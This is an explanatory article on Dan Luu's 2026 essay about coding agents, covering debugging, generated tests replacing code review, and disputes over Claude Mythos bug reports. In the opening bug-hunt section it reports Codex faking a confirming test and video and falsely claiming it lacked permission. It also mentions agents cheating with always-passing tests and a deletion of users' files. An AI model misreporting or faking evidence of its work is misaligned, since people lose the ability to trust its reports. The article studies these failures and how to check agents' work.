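# Dan Luu's 2026 notes on heavy use of AI coding agents

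## The essay, its author and the tools it describes

*Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding from Galapagos Island* is a long essay about writing software with AI. The programmer Dan Luu published it on his blog in early July 2026, after about eight months of heavy work with coding agents, which are programs that take a request in ordinary English and then repeatedly write, run and revise code. He had found them very useful but also very unreliable. An agent would name the cause of a bug and support the claim with evidence it had made up. Luu opens by remarking that agents do things that would get any human employee fired, and that he responded by starting a thousand more of them. Most of the essay is about how that response could be sensible.

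The essay's sections are loosely connected, and Luu tells readers they can skip around. He covers software testing, a prompt trick that was popular at his workplace, the variation in agents' results, published rankings of models, data analysis, a program that plays a board game, and the scripts he uses to keep agents running for days.

Luu's list of posts gives only the month of publication. A search index stored a copy on July 4, and two days later the essay led TLDR's *State of coding agents, running LLMs locally, just learn SQL* (2026), an issue of a daily newsletter for developers, with a listed reading time of 92 minutes. The text has changed since. Luu wrote the draft before Anthropic released its model Fable, then ran some Fable experiments, and later added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to his graphs. Programmers were using GPT-5.6 by about July 20, when the blogger Simon Willison (2026)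 quoted an explanation of why it had deleted some users' files. Luu added further notes in August and September. A passage about GPT-5.6 can therefore sit next to one he wrote months earlier, when GPT-5.5 was the newest model he had.

### Luu and the Galapagos joke

Luu spent about the first decade of his career at Centaur, a company that designed processors, and left in 2013. Centaur relied on machine-generated tests where most software companies rely on code review, and Luu says his biases come from this. He has since worked at much larger software companies. In 2026 he was working at one that used what he calls a traditional workflow, in which a person reviews each change.

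Luu is better known for his blog. It started as a place to jot down thoughts. In *About The Blog*, he says it gets millions of hits a month and mentions professors who cite it in their courses. Its main theme is measurement. In a typical post, which Willison linked to in 2017, Luu used a 240-frame-per-second camera to time the gap between pressing a key and seeing the character appear on computers from four decades. An Apple IIe from 1983 responded faster than much newer machines. Other posts cover slow web pages, how often software projects break their own builds, and widely cited studies that Luu thinks are wrong. Two posts from 2015 look like precursors to the 2026 essay. One is about how to test software given how little effort companies put into testing, and the other is titled "AI doesn't have to be very good to displace humans".

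The July 2026 essay was Luu's first public post since October 2024. In between, he kept writing for paying subscribers. Those posts included several sets of benchmarking exercises and a March 2026 piece on building game-playing programs.

The "Galapagos Island" of the title is Luu's joke about his own isolation, after the islands whose animals evolved apart from their mainland relatives. He moved to Vancouver in 2020, lost touch with much of the technology world, and has read little social media for several years. He assumed that any point he could make about AI had already appeared two years earlier in a post he hadn't seen. He changed his mind in May 2026, after talking with some visitors from San Francisco who seemed to him close to the cutting edge and still found parts of his workflow interesting. The joke has some truth in it, since in 2025 he was queuing copies of the same prompt to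 keep an agent working, unaware that other programmers called nearly the same habit the "Ralph loop".

Luu is imprecise about when he started using AI heavily. At the top of the essay he says he has used it fairly heavily "since last November", but a few paragraphs later he says he was using coding agents heavily "mid-late last year". He places the bug hunt that won him over in the middle of 2025, with GPT "maybe 5.0 or 5.1", but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August of that year, so late summer is about the earliest it can have happened. He probably experimented through the second half of 2025 and was relying on agents by around November.

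Despite his isolation, Luu took up the tools in earnest at about the time many well-connected programmers changed their minds about them. Willison (2026) has a blog tag for the "November 2025 inflection", when he thinks coding agents became really good, and he quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy putting the change in December.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent combines a large language model (LLM) with a program called a harness. The LLM, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, takes in text and produces text. It can't open a file or start a program by itself, so the harness does this for it. OpenAI's harness is Codex and Anthropic's is Claude Code, but there are many others. The TLDR issue that featured Luu also pointed to a survey of 35 actively maintained agents for the command line alone.

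Suppose a programmer types that a calendar shows the wrong month and asks why. The harness sends this to the model, together with standing instructions and a list of tools for searching, opening and editing files and running commands. The model outputs a request to use one of the tools, such as a search for the calendar code. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text so far, and sends it all back. The model can then use the search results to request a file. This repeats, perhaps for hundreds of steps, until the model produces a final answer with no tool request.

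This arrangement lets an agent check its work by running the code it has just written, an ability Willison treats as the defining feature of such agents. It also lets the agent do damage. The files deleted in July 2026 mostly belonged to people who had given Codex full access to their machines with the usual protections off. The model made an error while trying to set up a temporary directory and deleted files it shouldn't have.

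Luu uses "agent" in the more common sense, to mean a model together with its harness, the software around it. Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, uses the word for the harness alone, and compares the model to a brain and the agent to a body. He thinks models have improved quickly while harnesses have stayed bad. His own harness, for example, split a feature into ten subtasks that could have been done in parallel, then did them one at a time. If he is right, some of the problems users attribute to a model are caused by its harness, and anyone who compares GPT in Codex with Claude in Claude Code is comparing the harnesses as well as the models.

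Models read and write text in *tokens*, fragments that average around four characters of English. Luu found that two instruction files totaling about 79,000 characters came to more than 20,000 tokens. Developers who use a model directly pay for each token it reads or writes. Long jobs get expensive because the harness keeps sending the growing transcript back to the model. When Luu had agents write a decompression program from its published specification, one attempt cost on the order of $20.

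The *effort level* is a setting for how much computation the agent uses on a task. In Luu's experiments the levels are, in increasing order, low, medium, high, xhigh ("extra high"), max and ultra. A *run* is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the finished result. Models' output is partly random, so the same agent with the same prompt and settings can do well on one run and badly on the next.

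A *test* is code that runs a program and checks the result. For a program that sorts numbers, a programmer might write a test by hand that inputs 3, 1, 2 and checks for 1, 2, 3. In *fuzzing*, a machine chooses the inputs and can try thousands of lists that no person would think of. Nobody has written down the right answer for each of those lists, so the test has to check something else. The crudest option is to look only for crashes. A better one is to check a rule that must hold for every list, for instance that the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the numbers that went in. Programmers call this *property-based testing*. Luu tends to say "fuzzing" for every kind of randomized testing. He recalls that people at Centaur just called randomized tests "tests", and only the hand-written kind needed a special name.

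A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models or ways of using them. AI researchers often call this an "eval." In one of Luu's benchmarks, the agent has to write a program that plays the card game Lost Cities and takes at most ten milliseconds per move.

### The models, then and now

Luu worked mostly in Codex. He had heard that OpenAI's subscriptions allowed more use for the money than Anthropic's, and he agreed after trying both. Over the period he covers, he went from GPT-5.0 or 5.1 to GPT-5.6, which comes in variants including Sol and Luna. He also discusses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and the newer Fable 5. He has more evidence on OpenAI's models because he ran the prompt-trick experiments on GPT models and added only a few runs with Opus 4.8 and Fable.

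None of these models is the latest any more. By late November 2026 Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra and Google had Gemini 4. By then the blogger minimaxir (2026), in *Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 made my overoptimized Rust code*, was using the new Anthropic models to speed up programs. A month earlier, minimaxir had written that OpenAI and Anthropic had cut prices by up to 80% within a few months. Luu's dollar figures date from mid-2026, so they are a poor guide to what the same work costs now.

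It is harder to say whether his findings about behavior still hold. Luu expects advice of this kind to go out of date quickly because, he argues, much of the skill in using agents is working around their failures, which developers try to fix with each new release. He says some failures that were common a year earlier had become much rarer by the time he wrote. But when he asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to plan a program that plays a board game, they came up with many of the same bad ideas that GPT-5.1 or 5.2 had given him months before, and Fable failed in the same ways until he had corrected it 15 or 20 times. So someone would have to test each of Luu's observations again on a newer model to know whether it still holds.

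### What kind of evidence it is

Much of the essay is personal experience. Luu describes it in detail and is frank about his mistakes, but it is one programmer's experience, the dates are vague, and some of the stories depend on his employer's support tickets, which outsiders can't inspect.

Luu also relies on friends. Max Bittker, who runs a startup that builds training environments for AI models, has done much more benchmarking than Luu has. Yossi Kreinin and Dennis Snell supply tips and cautionary tales. Luu chose whom to ask, and he warns that one remark he passes on is a loose paraphrase from memory. Several of these people agree with him that one model invents explanations more often than another. Their agreement is a reason to look into the claim, and Luu treats it as one. He notes that two published benchmarks point in the opposite direction and says he doesn't know why.

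Luu says he spent about 15 seconds prompting an agent to create each of his three main benchmarks, and he advises against reading too much into the results. However, he repeated one comparison up to 50 times per condition, while a typical online claim about a new model rests on a handful of tries. He also checked outlying results to see whether the agent had cheated or the machine had been busy. Repetition reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't make up for a narrow choice of tasks, and two of the three benchmarks ask for much the same thing, a faster version of existing code.

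This interest in numbers sets Luu apart from most programmers writing about agents at the time. In *Notes from the AI Coding Transition*, Schwartz (2026) collected passages from essays of February to July 2026. Their main subjects are grief for a craft, tiredness, fading skills, and code that nobody on a team understands any longer. Luu barely mentions these subjects and concentrates on finding out what works.

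TLDR, which claims 470,000 subscribers for its software newsletter, soon summarized the essay as a contrast between how much agents speed up work and how far people can rely on what they produce. Luu also soon revisited parts of it himself. In August 2026 he criticized two popular rankings of coding models in *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*. Aaron Levin, who used to run an evals team at Anthropic, reviewed the reasoning and agreed with it. Luu compared programming languages for agents in another August post, and in September he tested his claim that agents are bad at testing, using 26 prompts and four ready-made sets of instructions. For the language and testing experiments, he wrote down his predictions, with a percentage on each, before he looked at the results.

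## Checking whether a bug an agent reports is real

The fabrication that led Luu to use agents heavily happened while he was studying how long features and bug fixes last before something breaks them. He needed to find the *commit*, or saved set of code changes, that had introduced one bug. A large project can have many thousands of commits, so programmers usually find the responsible one by binary search. They check whether the bug is present halfway through the range, discard the half that can't contain the cause, and repeat, so a thousand commits take about ten checks. The version-control program Git has a command for this, `git bisect`.

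Each check needs some way to tell whether the bug is there, but the code had no tests. The bug involved interacting with the user interface, and Luu didn't think he was qualified to write a test for it. So he gave Codex two dates and asked it to find the commit between them.

### The fabricated video

Codex's first answer was a commit from after the second date, which couldn't be right. Luu pointed this out, and Codex named another obviously wrong commit "once or twice", as he recalls, before naming one that looked plausible. He asked it to prove or disprove its theory. Codex reported that it had written a test and that the test confirmed the commit as the cause.

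He next asked for a video of the bug in the full application, running in the browser setup that developers at his company normally use for testing. Codex answered that it didn't have permission, which was false, since it made such a video when he asked again later. At first, it instead offered a recording made with Playwright, a tool that controls a browser from a script. The recording showed the feature working before the commit and failing after it.

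Luu found the video convincing, but something about it felt wrong, so he ran the two versions and tried to trigger the bug by hand. Codex had faked the whole demonstration by building an artificial browser environment in which the bug seemed to occur, and filming that.

The next commit the agent named was the right one. Luu still counts the episode as a huge time saver, which is plausible given how little he had to test. He could dismiss the early answers on sight, which left two commits worth testing by hand. Each took two tries, one on the version just before the commit and one on the version just after. The wrong answers did little harm because he checked them before using them. If he had believed the video, he would have put a false data point into his study, and a colleague fixing the bug might have changed code that had nothing to do with it.

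The video was poor proof because Codex had produced both the claim and the evidence for it. A video can show different behavior in two clips, but not which program was running or whether the commit caused the difference. Anyone who watched this one would have concluded that the feature worked before the commit and failed after it, because the problem was in the code that set up the scene, which never appears on screen.

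### Making the agent run the code

When a bug appeared and Luu only asked agents to explain it, their explanation was completely wrong "maybe 50% of the time or so", even after several rounds in which separate agents analyzed the problem independently and compared conclusions.

The most likely explanation for this result is that the agents shared their mistakes. Several copies of one model reading the same code will tend to find the same explanation plausible. If their mistakes were unrelated, agents choosing among hundreds of commits should rarely pick the same wrong one, and comparing their answers should expose most errors.

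Luu got a much larger improvement by making the agent run code to test its hypothesis. For a suspect commit, the agent builds the versions before and after it and tries to trigger the bug in each. Requiring this removed most of the wrong explanations. In his experience, a simple prompt with this requirement works better than a group of agents that analyze the problem separately and cross-check each other. Doing both seems to work better still.

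Running the code helps because the result comes from the program. An agent that has only read the code can explain coherently how almost any commit might have caused the bug, and a second agent can find that explanation persuasive. If the bug also occurs in the version before that commit, the explanation is wrong.

But the fake video also came from running code, and so did the earlier confirming test, according to Codex. An agent can report a test it never ran, which someone can catch by checking the harness's record of commands. It can also run a test that has nothing to do with the real application. In that case the record looks fine, so someone has to read the test to catch the problem.

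Luu's stronger checks address this second failure. He has agents reproduce the bug repeatedly and independently, so that a trick in one agent's setup is less likely to determine the result. He also asks for a video or other artifact, then has the artifact and the code behind it reviewed separately. In the Codex episode, a reviewer who saw only the video would probably have approved it, but the artificial environment was plainly visible in the Playwright script.

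He also gives his reviewers different personas. One prompt from the spring of 2026 asked for independent reviews by Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux; Kyle Kingsbury, known for finding failures in databases; the engineers Marc Brooker and Thomas Ptacek; Luu himself; and four contrarians. He finds it silly to use his own name. He wrote the prompt to keep a long run on track, but says the same arrangement improved debugging, though a person was still needed.

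A persona can change where the model looks, but it doesn't add any facts about a commit. The "dan luu" reviewer tended to demand measurements and sometimes objected that the others were rationalizing, while "linus torvalds" pushed back on complexity. A contrarian prompt tells the model to look for reasons a conclusion is wrong, which is useful when every other agent has accepted the same neat explanation. That instruction will also produce some bad objections, and running the code is again the best way to settle them.

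The order of these checks is Luu's impression from his own debugging, and the 50% is a rough estimate. Almost everything he has tried has reduced false positives, meaning reported bugs that aren't bugs, and he thinks any reasonable combination will do unless someone is working at a scale where the cost of checking matters. That fits the reasoning above, since most of these checks would catch a careless guess. The fake video is a harder case, and a person caught it by using the actual application.

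### From a support ticket to a proposed fix

At work, Luu has built a pipeline that goes from customers' support tickets to *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they go into the product. The tickets arrive by chat or email, and agents try to find and fix the bug behind each one. Luu would have preferred to start from metrics, logs and traces, the records software keeps of its own operation, but for most bugs his company's records don't contain the right information.

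A person reviews every one of these fixes, as with any other change at the company. So far Luu knows of no false positives. Reviewers have occasionally disagreed about the right fix, or whether something was a bug or just confusing behavior that needed clearing up. He leaves those cases out of the count because reasonable people could take either side.

This record looks far better than being wrong half the time, but the pipeline's agents have an easier task. Codex had to pick out one commit from a long history in the opening story, while an agent in the pipeline only has to find something that is really broken, and the reviewer can compare the faulty code with the proposed fix. The clean record is also weaker evidence if there were few fixes or if the reviewers didn't look hard enough to notice false positives.

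The count doesn't include another kind of error. Suppose a customer reports that a page won't save. An agent finds a real bug that stops pages from saving, and a reviewer approves the fix. The customer's page may still not save, because something else was wrong with it. Luu acknowledges that tickets generally don't contain enough information to be sure that a fix dealt with the bug the customer ran into, and he claims only that the pipeline fixes bugs with similar symptoms. One way to learn more would be to check whether tickets of the same kind become rarer after each fix.

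### The dispute over Mythos's bug reports

Luu was the only recipient of Codex's claim, so he could check it himself. In computer security, companies now use models to search other people's code for *vulnerabilities*, bugs that an attacker could exploit, and some of the people who receive the reports didn't ask for them. The best-known model used this way is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to selected organizations because it considered the model dangerously good at finding such bugs, and began Project Glasswing to get important software fixed first. It also used Mythos on open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteer maintainers.

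Since the spring, Anthropic has published running totals of its reports, and outsiders have compared them with what maintainers found.

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes how the company checks reported bugs. An outside security firm, or sometimes Anthropic itself, reproduces the bug and reassesses its severity. If the bug is real, they check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the maintainers. This is close to what Luu did with the video, except that a professional reproduces the bug.

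By then Mythos had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real. They agreed that 1,094 of the 1,752 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating.

The totals had grown by November 2, when a public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidates from Mythos and other Claude models. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%).

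That count is much larger than any in Luu's essay, and the rate is much better than his 50%. But the tasks are very different. Luu wanted the cause of one particular bug, so Codex had to name a cause, while a model searching for vulnerabilities can report whatever it finds. Many of the published findings are also memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for it. Standard tools can detect those automatically while the program runs, but no such tool detects a fault in how a calendar responds to clicks.

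The 94.2% also comes from a selected group. Anthropic prioritizes findings of high and critical severity, so the rate could be quite different among the 31,590 candidates that no outside firm has reviewed. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* raised this problem when the available figures covered just 198 findings, arguing that the important number was the false alarm rate in the model's unfiltered output, which outsiders couldn't see. It also cited research on similar models, in which AI that detected nearly every real bug also reported plausible vulnerabilities in repaired code, where the researchers knew the bug was gone.

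Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts duplicates and "won't fix" findings as true positives. "Won't fix" findings are real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to deal with, for instance because the affected code is hard to reach. A true positive can therefore still waste a maintainer's time, such as when it repeats a known bug. Anthropic says it has to rely on the firms' verdicts because the maintainers' verdicts come later. It considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure. Of the 5,087 findings it had reported by November 2, it knew of 629 that maintainers had patched.

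Anthropic sent 3,225 of those 5,087 reports, or 63%, directly to maintainers without review by an outside firm, and it warns on its dashboard that these may contain false positives. The other 1,862 came from the reviewed group. A maintainer could therefore receive several bad reports in a row even if the 94.2% figure is correct, because that figure describes a different set of reports.

Anthropic states in its policy, *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, that it aims to send human-reviewed reports at a pace maintainers can handle. In May, it counted 1,129 reports that it had sent directly to maintainers, at their request, "without further assessment", which fits poorly with the aim of human review. Other maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

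The most detailed account by someone who receives such reports comes from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a report on about 178,000 lines of curl's code. Someone else ran the model for him because he never got the access he had been promised. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. It judged another to be an ordinary bug and the other three to be false positives, because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions.

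According to the report's notes on method, several agents read the files in parallel, and the main session then checked each finding by rereading the source code. This helps explain what the report means by "confirmed". Luu's experience suggests that checking is weak when a model rereads code and agrees with itself. But running the code might not have prevented the three false positives either. A test could have shown curl behaving exactly as the report described, and the behavior would still have been documented and known. Whether it was a vulnerability depended on what the curl project promises its users, and Luu's colleagues disagree about the same sort of question when they handle support tickets.

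The same report did well on ordinary bugs. By Stenberg's account, it described about twenty clearly, with barely any false positives, and his team was fixing the ones it agreed with. He thinks the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, but he also thinks AI tools find flaws much better than traditional code analyzers do. Earlier AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months, so the easier bugs were gone by the time Mythos searched the code.

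Five findings in curl, an unusually well-tested program, can't establish a general rate. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, calls the curl result real but not decisive and notes that Firefox and Palo Alto Networks reported the opposite. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. The fixes are better evidence than a count of reports because Mozilla's own developers had to decide that each bug was worth repairing. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs and considers Mythos's false positive rate better than human testers'.

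Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public list of findings about five months into the program. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. He counted 202 findings marked as fixed and 245 marked as withdrawn, which made him doubt the true-positive rate, then 91.4%. The comparison is weak evidence about that rate, because Anthropic marks a finding as withdrawn if it retracts the finding, if the bug was already known, or if an edit to the details created a new entry. A real bug can also go unfixed for months because nobody has had time to fix it.

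In his figures on severity, Claude rated 91.5% of the findings that both it and a maintainer had assessed as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Outside reviewers had agreed with 62.4% of Mythos's high and critical ratings in May, so two separate groups found that the model overstates how serious its findings are. This matters to a maintainer with fifty unread reports, who has to use the ratings to decide which to open first.

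Garrity also found 18 bugs that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. He expects this to happen more often as unreported findings get older. In November, Anthropic lowered its total of reported findings after discovering that many duplicated others on its list.

Reports from AI tools in general seem to have improved. Stenberg had long complained about worthless ones, but according to CyberScoop, he says the flood has tapered off significantly since March. Now people can't check the reports fast enough. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Less than four weeks later, there were almost 38,000 candidates, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376.

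## Using generated tests in place of code review

Programmers who run many agents have the same problem as those maintainers, because agents write code faster than people can read it. Luu thinks a team can stop reviewing every change if its tests are good enough, and he says he would be fairly comfortable shipping a lot of agent-written code that way.

One person with agents can easily produce more code than ten people can review. Luu argues from his first job, at the processor company Centaur, which didn't review code by default and shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. It relied on machine-generated tests instead, and he says the same methods work on ordinary software. Typical software companies review their code and ship far more bugs. When a company with millions of users says dropping review is too risky, Luu answers that its current process already has a much worse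 record than Centaur's.

This argument supports dropping code review only at a company that tests roughly as Centaur did, not at one that stops reviewing and keeps its old tests.

Luu estimates that the typical company has maybe a thousand times as many bugs per person as Centaur. Centaur had about 40 engineers, so one bug a year comes to 0.025 per engineer. A thousand times that is 25 bugs per engineer per year, or about one every two weeks. That's believable if every small fault counts, but it seems high for significant bugs alone. Luu has no figures for the typical company, so the ratio is a guess.

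### How Centaur tested

When Luu left in 2013, Centaur had roughly 20 logic designers, 20 test engineers and 1,000 machines. The machines took up half a floor of the building and ran tests at all hours. About 80% of them generated and ran new tests, and the rest reran old ones. Whenever a test found a bug that someone later fixed, Centaur kept the test forever in case the bug came back. By 2013, the full set of these *regression tests* took three months to run.

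Designers couldn't wait three months to save a change, so they first ran a short list of tests that took about ten minutes on the fastest machines Centaur could buy. The rest ran afterwards. One or two engineers sorted through the new failures, rejected the false positives and fixed the test generator when it was the cause. Designers could ask for a review if they thought something was particularly tricky.

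Centaur had almost no hand-written tests and no *unit tests*, which check one small piece of a program in isolation. Luu says the reason was efficiency. Centaur had a much smaller team than its competitors, and it couldn't have hired enough people to write unit tests for every piece.

Centaur's test engineers were specialists, and testing was as good a career there as design. Luu thinks this was probably the biggest difference between Centaur and a software company. He admits that software companies can't hire such people, because hardly any exist outside hardware. Centaur's record therefore depended partly on a skill that most of his readers' employers don't have.

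He estimates that testing took 55% of Centaur's engineering effort, leaving 45% for development. Half the engineers tested full time. For about 10% of the time, the company also stopped adding features and everyone looked for bugs, which added a tenth of the designers' half, or 5%. With no testing at all, Centaur could have put 1/0.45, or about 2.2 times, as much effort into development.

But software companies already do some testing, so 2.2 overstates what they would give up. In a footnote, Luu guesses that Centaur spent about twice as much of its effort on testing as a traditional software company does. If so, such a company spends 27.5% of its effort on testing and 72.5% on development, and switching to Centaur's proportions would cut its development effort by 38%. Neither the 2.2 nor the 38% includes the machines, of which Centaur had 25 per engineer.

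The evidence for Centaur's low bug rate is Luu's memory. In *Testing v. informal reasoning*, Luu recalls two bugs that customers found during his seven and a half years there. One was a manufacturing fault, which has no equivalent in software. The other, found in sample chips, was a logic error in the cache, the processor's fast built-in memory. Two bugs are few enough to remember reliably, but the count leaves out any that customers never noticed or reported.

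Centaur once had a group of people read all of its code, and as Luu remembers it, they found a low single-digit number of bugs. He concedes that people who rarely review code may be bad at it, but he still thinks the best reviewer imaginable would find far fewer bugs per hour than Centaur's median test engineer. The experiment doesn't settle this, because Centaur tested its code constantly and had probably removed most of the bugs before the reviewers read it. Review could find much more in code with worse tests.

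### Why new tests find more bugs than old ones

Suppose a program gives the wrong answer for one input in every thousand, and nobody knows which inputs. If a programmer writes a test for one input, it has a 0.1% chance of finding the bug. If the test passes, running it another 999 times on the same code won't help, because the program will do the same thing each time.

Now suppose a machine picks a thousand inputs at random. The chance that all of them miss the bug is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of finding it is about 63%. With five thousand inputs, the chance of finding it is over 99%.

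Software companies usually rerun the same tests for each proposed change, which Luu calls extraordinarily inefficient. He has a point, but the code is different each time, so a repeated test can still find something the latest change broke. A fixed test is also predictable. The blogger nelhage argues that nobody wants a new, unrelated failure while the programmer is waiting for quick feedback on a change. Centaur avoided this conflict by keeping its ten-minute check separate from the search for new bugs. A software team could do the same with one spare machine.

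Purely random testing would take too long to find some bugs. In *Given that we spend little effort on testing, how should we test software?*, Luu wrote a toy function that fails only if it receives four numbers whose last sixteen bits are all ones. Even if a random test supplies exactly four numbers, the chance that they all meet this condition is 1 in 2^64. At a million tests a second, finding the bug would take hundreds of thousands of years on average.

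A generator that used the methods of AFL, a well-known fuzzer, found the bug almost immediately. AFL tries values that tend to trigger bugs. It also tracks which parts of the program each input reaches, and when an input reaches new code, AFL makes small changes to that input and tries again. On the toy function, it can therefore find the four numbers one at a time instead of all at once.

### How a test knows the right answer

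A generated test checks a rule instead of a known answer, so a weak rule lets bugs through. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues give the example, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, of a sorting test that checks only that no number is larger than the one after it. A broken program that always returned an empty list would pass.

Dennis Snell and Jon Surrell, who work on WordPress, used a cleverer rule when they fuzzed its code for handling HTML, the language of web pages. Part of that code *normalizes* HTML, meaning it rewrites messy input in a standard form. Normalizing twice should give the same result as normalizing once, so a test can do both to any random page and compare the results. Inside an obsolete tag called `xmp`, the code turned `<` into `&lt;` the first time and into `&amp;lt;` the second. The comparison exposes the bug without anyone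 having to specify the correct output.

The same code also left out the contents of `iframe` tags, which embed one page in another. Comparing the output of one pass with the output of two can't catch this, because the contents are missing from both. Catching it takes another rule, such as requiring that normalizing never lose text.

Sometimes only a program's maintainers know how it is supposed to behave. An agent that Maaz and colleagues built reported a bug in a date library, which put Easter on a day other than Sunday in some years of the Julian calendar. The maintainers said this was intended and came from the difference between two calendar systems.

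### Whether the method carries over from chips

Chips seem to have an advantage here over something like a sign-up page, which has no comparable specification. A processor has a written instruction set that defines what every instruction must do, so engineers can write a simple, slow program, known as a *reference model*, that follows those definitions. They then run the same random instructions on the model and on the new design, and any difference is a bug in one or the other.

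When he moved from chips to software, Luu thought this kind of objection might be right. He says he has since tried the method on every kind of software people told him it couldn't work for, and it has worked every time. He adds that the objection usually comes from people who misunderstand how hardware development works. However, he doesn't list the programs or the bugs he found, so outsiders can't judge how difficult those cases were.

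Luu was more cautious in his 2015 post, where he wrote that software bugs are much easier to fix than hardware bugs, so it makes sense to put much less effort into avoiding them. He described a hardware company where experts wrote custom test generators and ran them on thousands of machines, and said this took far more effort than almost any software could justify. Agents weaken that objection because they make a generator easy to write, although getting a good one out of them is harder. Software tests also run much faster. A short hardware test can take minutes because a computer has to simulate the chip, and the same computer can run a huge number of software tests in that time.

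The 2015 post also gives evidence from software. Luu retells a story by John Hughes, who co-invented the testing tool QuickCheck, about a database that kept corrupting its files. The developers had spent more than a month on the problem. QuickCheck found five bugs in less than a day, and the problem never came back after the developers fixed them. Reproducing each bug took only one record and at most five function calls. Luu also cites a study of severe failures in distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. Very simple tests could have caught 58% of those failures.

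Luu says that almost every software group he knows of that is serious about reliability does something similar, and he mentions database teams in particular. *Random Fuzzy Thoughts* (2023), a post from the TigerBeetle database team, describes heavy use of randomized testing and covers practical problems such as reproducing a random failure.

Most of these examples are programs with a clear right answer. A database should return what someone stored in it, and HTML has a written standard. Where there is no usable standard, existing programs can sometimes take its place. Willison used six implementations of a standard to produce a test suite, then had an agent write a new implementation that passed it. This works less well when the existing programs are supposed to differ, as text-search tools with different pattern languages do. For a product with no predecessor, someone has to decide what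 the rules are. Published examples of such products would do the most to support the claim that the method works on everything.

### Fuzzing compared with asking a model to find bugs

An alternative to fuzzing is to ask a model to read the code and look for bugs. Luu has tried both "quite a few times". He says fuzzing usually finds a bug sooner, and that it clearly does better on the number of bugs and the rate of false positives. Asking a model sometimes does better because its results vary so much. He has published no data on this comparison, so readers can't check how many programs he tried or how much time he gave each method.

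Other people have found bugs after taking Luu's advice. One skeptic on Mastodon had Claude fuzz some code and found several classes of bugs worth fixing. Snell told Luu that he and Surrell had found bugs in their own code and, with fairly little effort, in the HTML specification, the three big browsers and other projects.

Part of that work is public in a WordPress ticket called *HTML API*, by Snell (username dmsnell). Besides the normalization bugs, fuzzing showed that the code failed to find the end of a script containing a stray `<`, split the attribute `xlink:href` into two attributes, and sometimes read past the end of a text. The work also uncovered a bug in an existing test that was supposed to check how WordPress handles invalid text encodings. The test had been feeding in ordinary digits instead, so it passed without checking this.

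The ticket is good evidence that fuzzing finds real bugs in widely used code. It doesn't show that fuzzing beats asking a model to find bugs, since there is no model audit of the same code to compare it with. Models were also involved throughout. Surrell credits Codex and Claude with writing fuzz tests, working out the causes of the bugs and drafting fixes.

Generated tests can produce many false positives too. The agent that Maaz and colleagues built wrote property-based tests for more than 100 Python packages and produced 984 bug reports. The researchers checked 50 of them and judged 56% to be real bugs and 32% to be real bugs worth reporting. After a model had scored all the reports, 86% of the top-scoring ones were real. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes a project that fuzzed libraries used in the Chromium browser, filed 30 vulnerabilities and dropped 52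 crashes that failed its checks. This kind of sorting, which was a full-time job for someone at Centaur, probably contributes a lot to the low false positive rate that Luu reports.

Some bugs are also hard to find with fuzzing. Browsers run a web page's code in a *sandbox*, a process with few permissions, so that a malicious page can't take over the computer. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* calls bugs that let an attacker escape the sandbox notoriously difficult to find with fuzzing. The model looks for these bugs by starting from a sandboxed process that the attacker already controls and searching for a way out. Mozilla had developed some fuzzing techniques for such bugs but found that AI analysis covered the area much more thoroughly.

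Luu's September 2026 experiment complicates his July claim. He had groups of agents implement the compression format Zstd, varied a short instruction about testing between groups, and scored the results with hidden tests. Compared with agents given no testing instruction, those told to use fuzzing did slightly worse, those told to audit their code did about as well, and those told to use property-based testing did a little better. Luu warns against reading much into the order.

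Fuzzing did poorly because most agents sent in random bytes, which the program rejected as invalid before reaching any interesting code. Agents generated properly structured random inputs in only 10 of 160 runs, and they found real bugs in half of those. So Luu's preference for fuzzing may well be right when he is directing it, but someone who just types "use fuzzing" shouldn't expect the same result.

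### Software factories

A *software factory* is a way of working in which agents write and ship code that no human reviews line by line. StrongDM, a security company, set up a team in July 2025 whose first rule was "no hand-coded software". The team soon needed a way to tell whether its code worked. Willison explains in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software without even looking at the code* that having agents write the tests only helps if they don't cheat, for example by writing a test that always passes. To address this, StrongDM drew on *scenario testing*, in which each test follows a realistic story about someone using the product.

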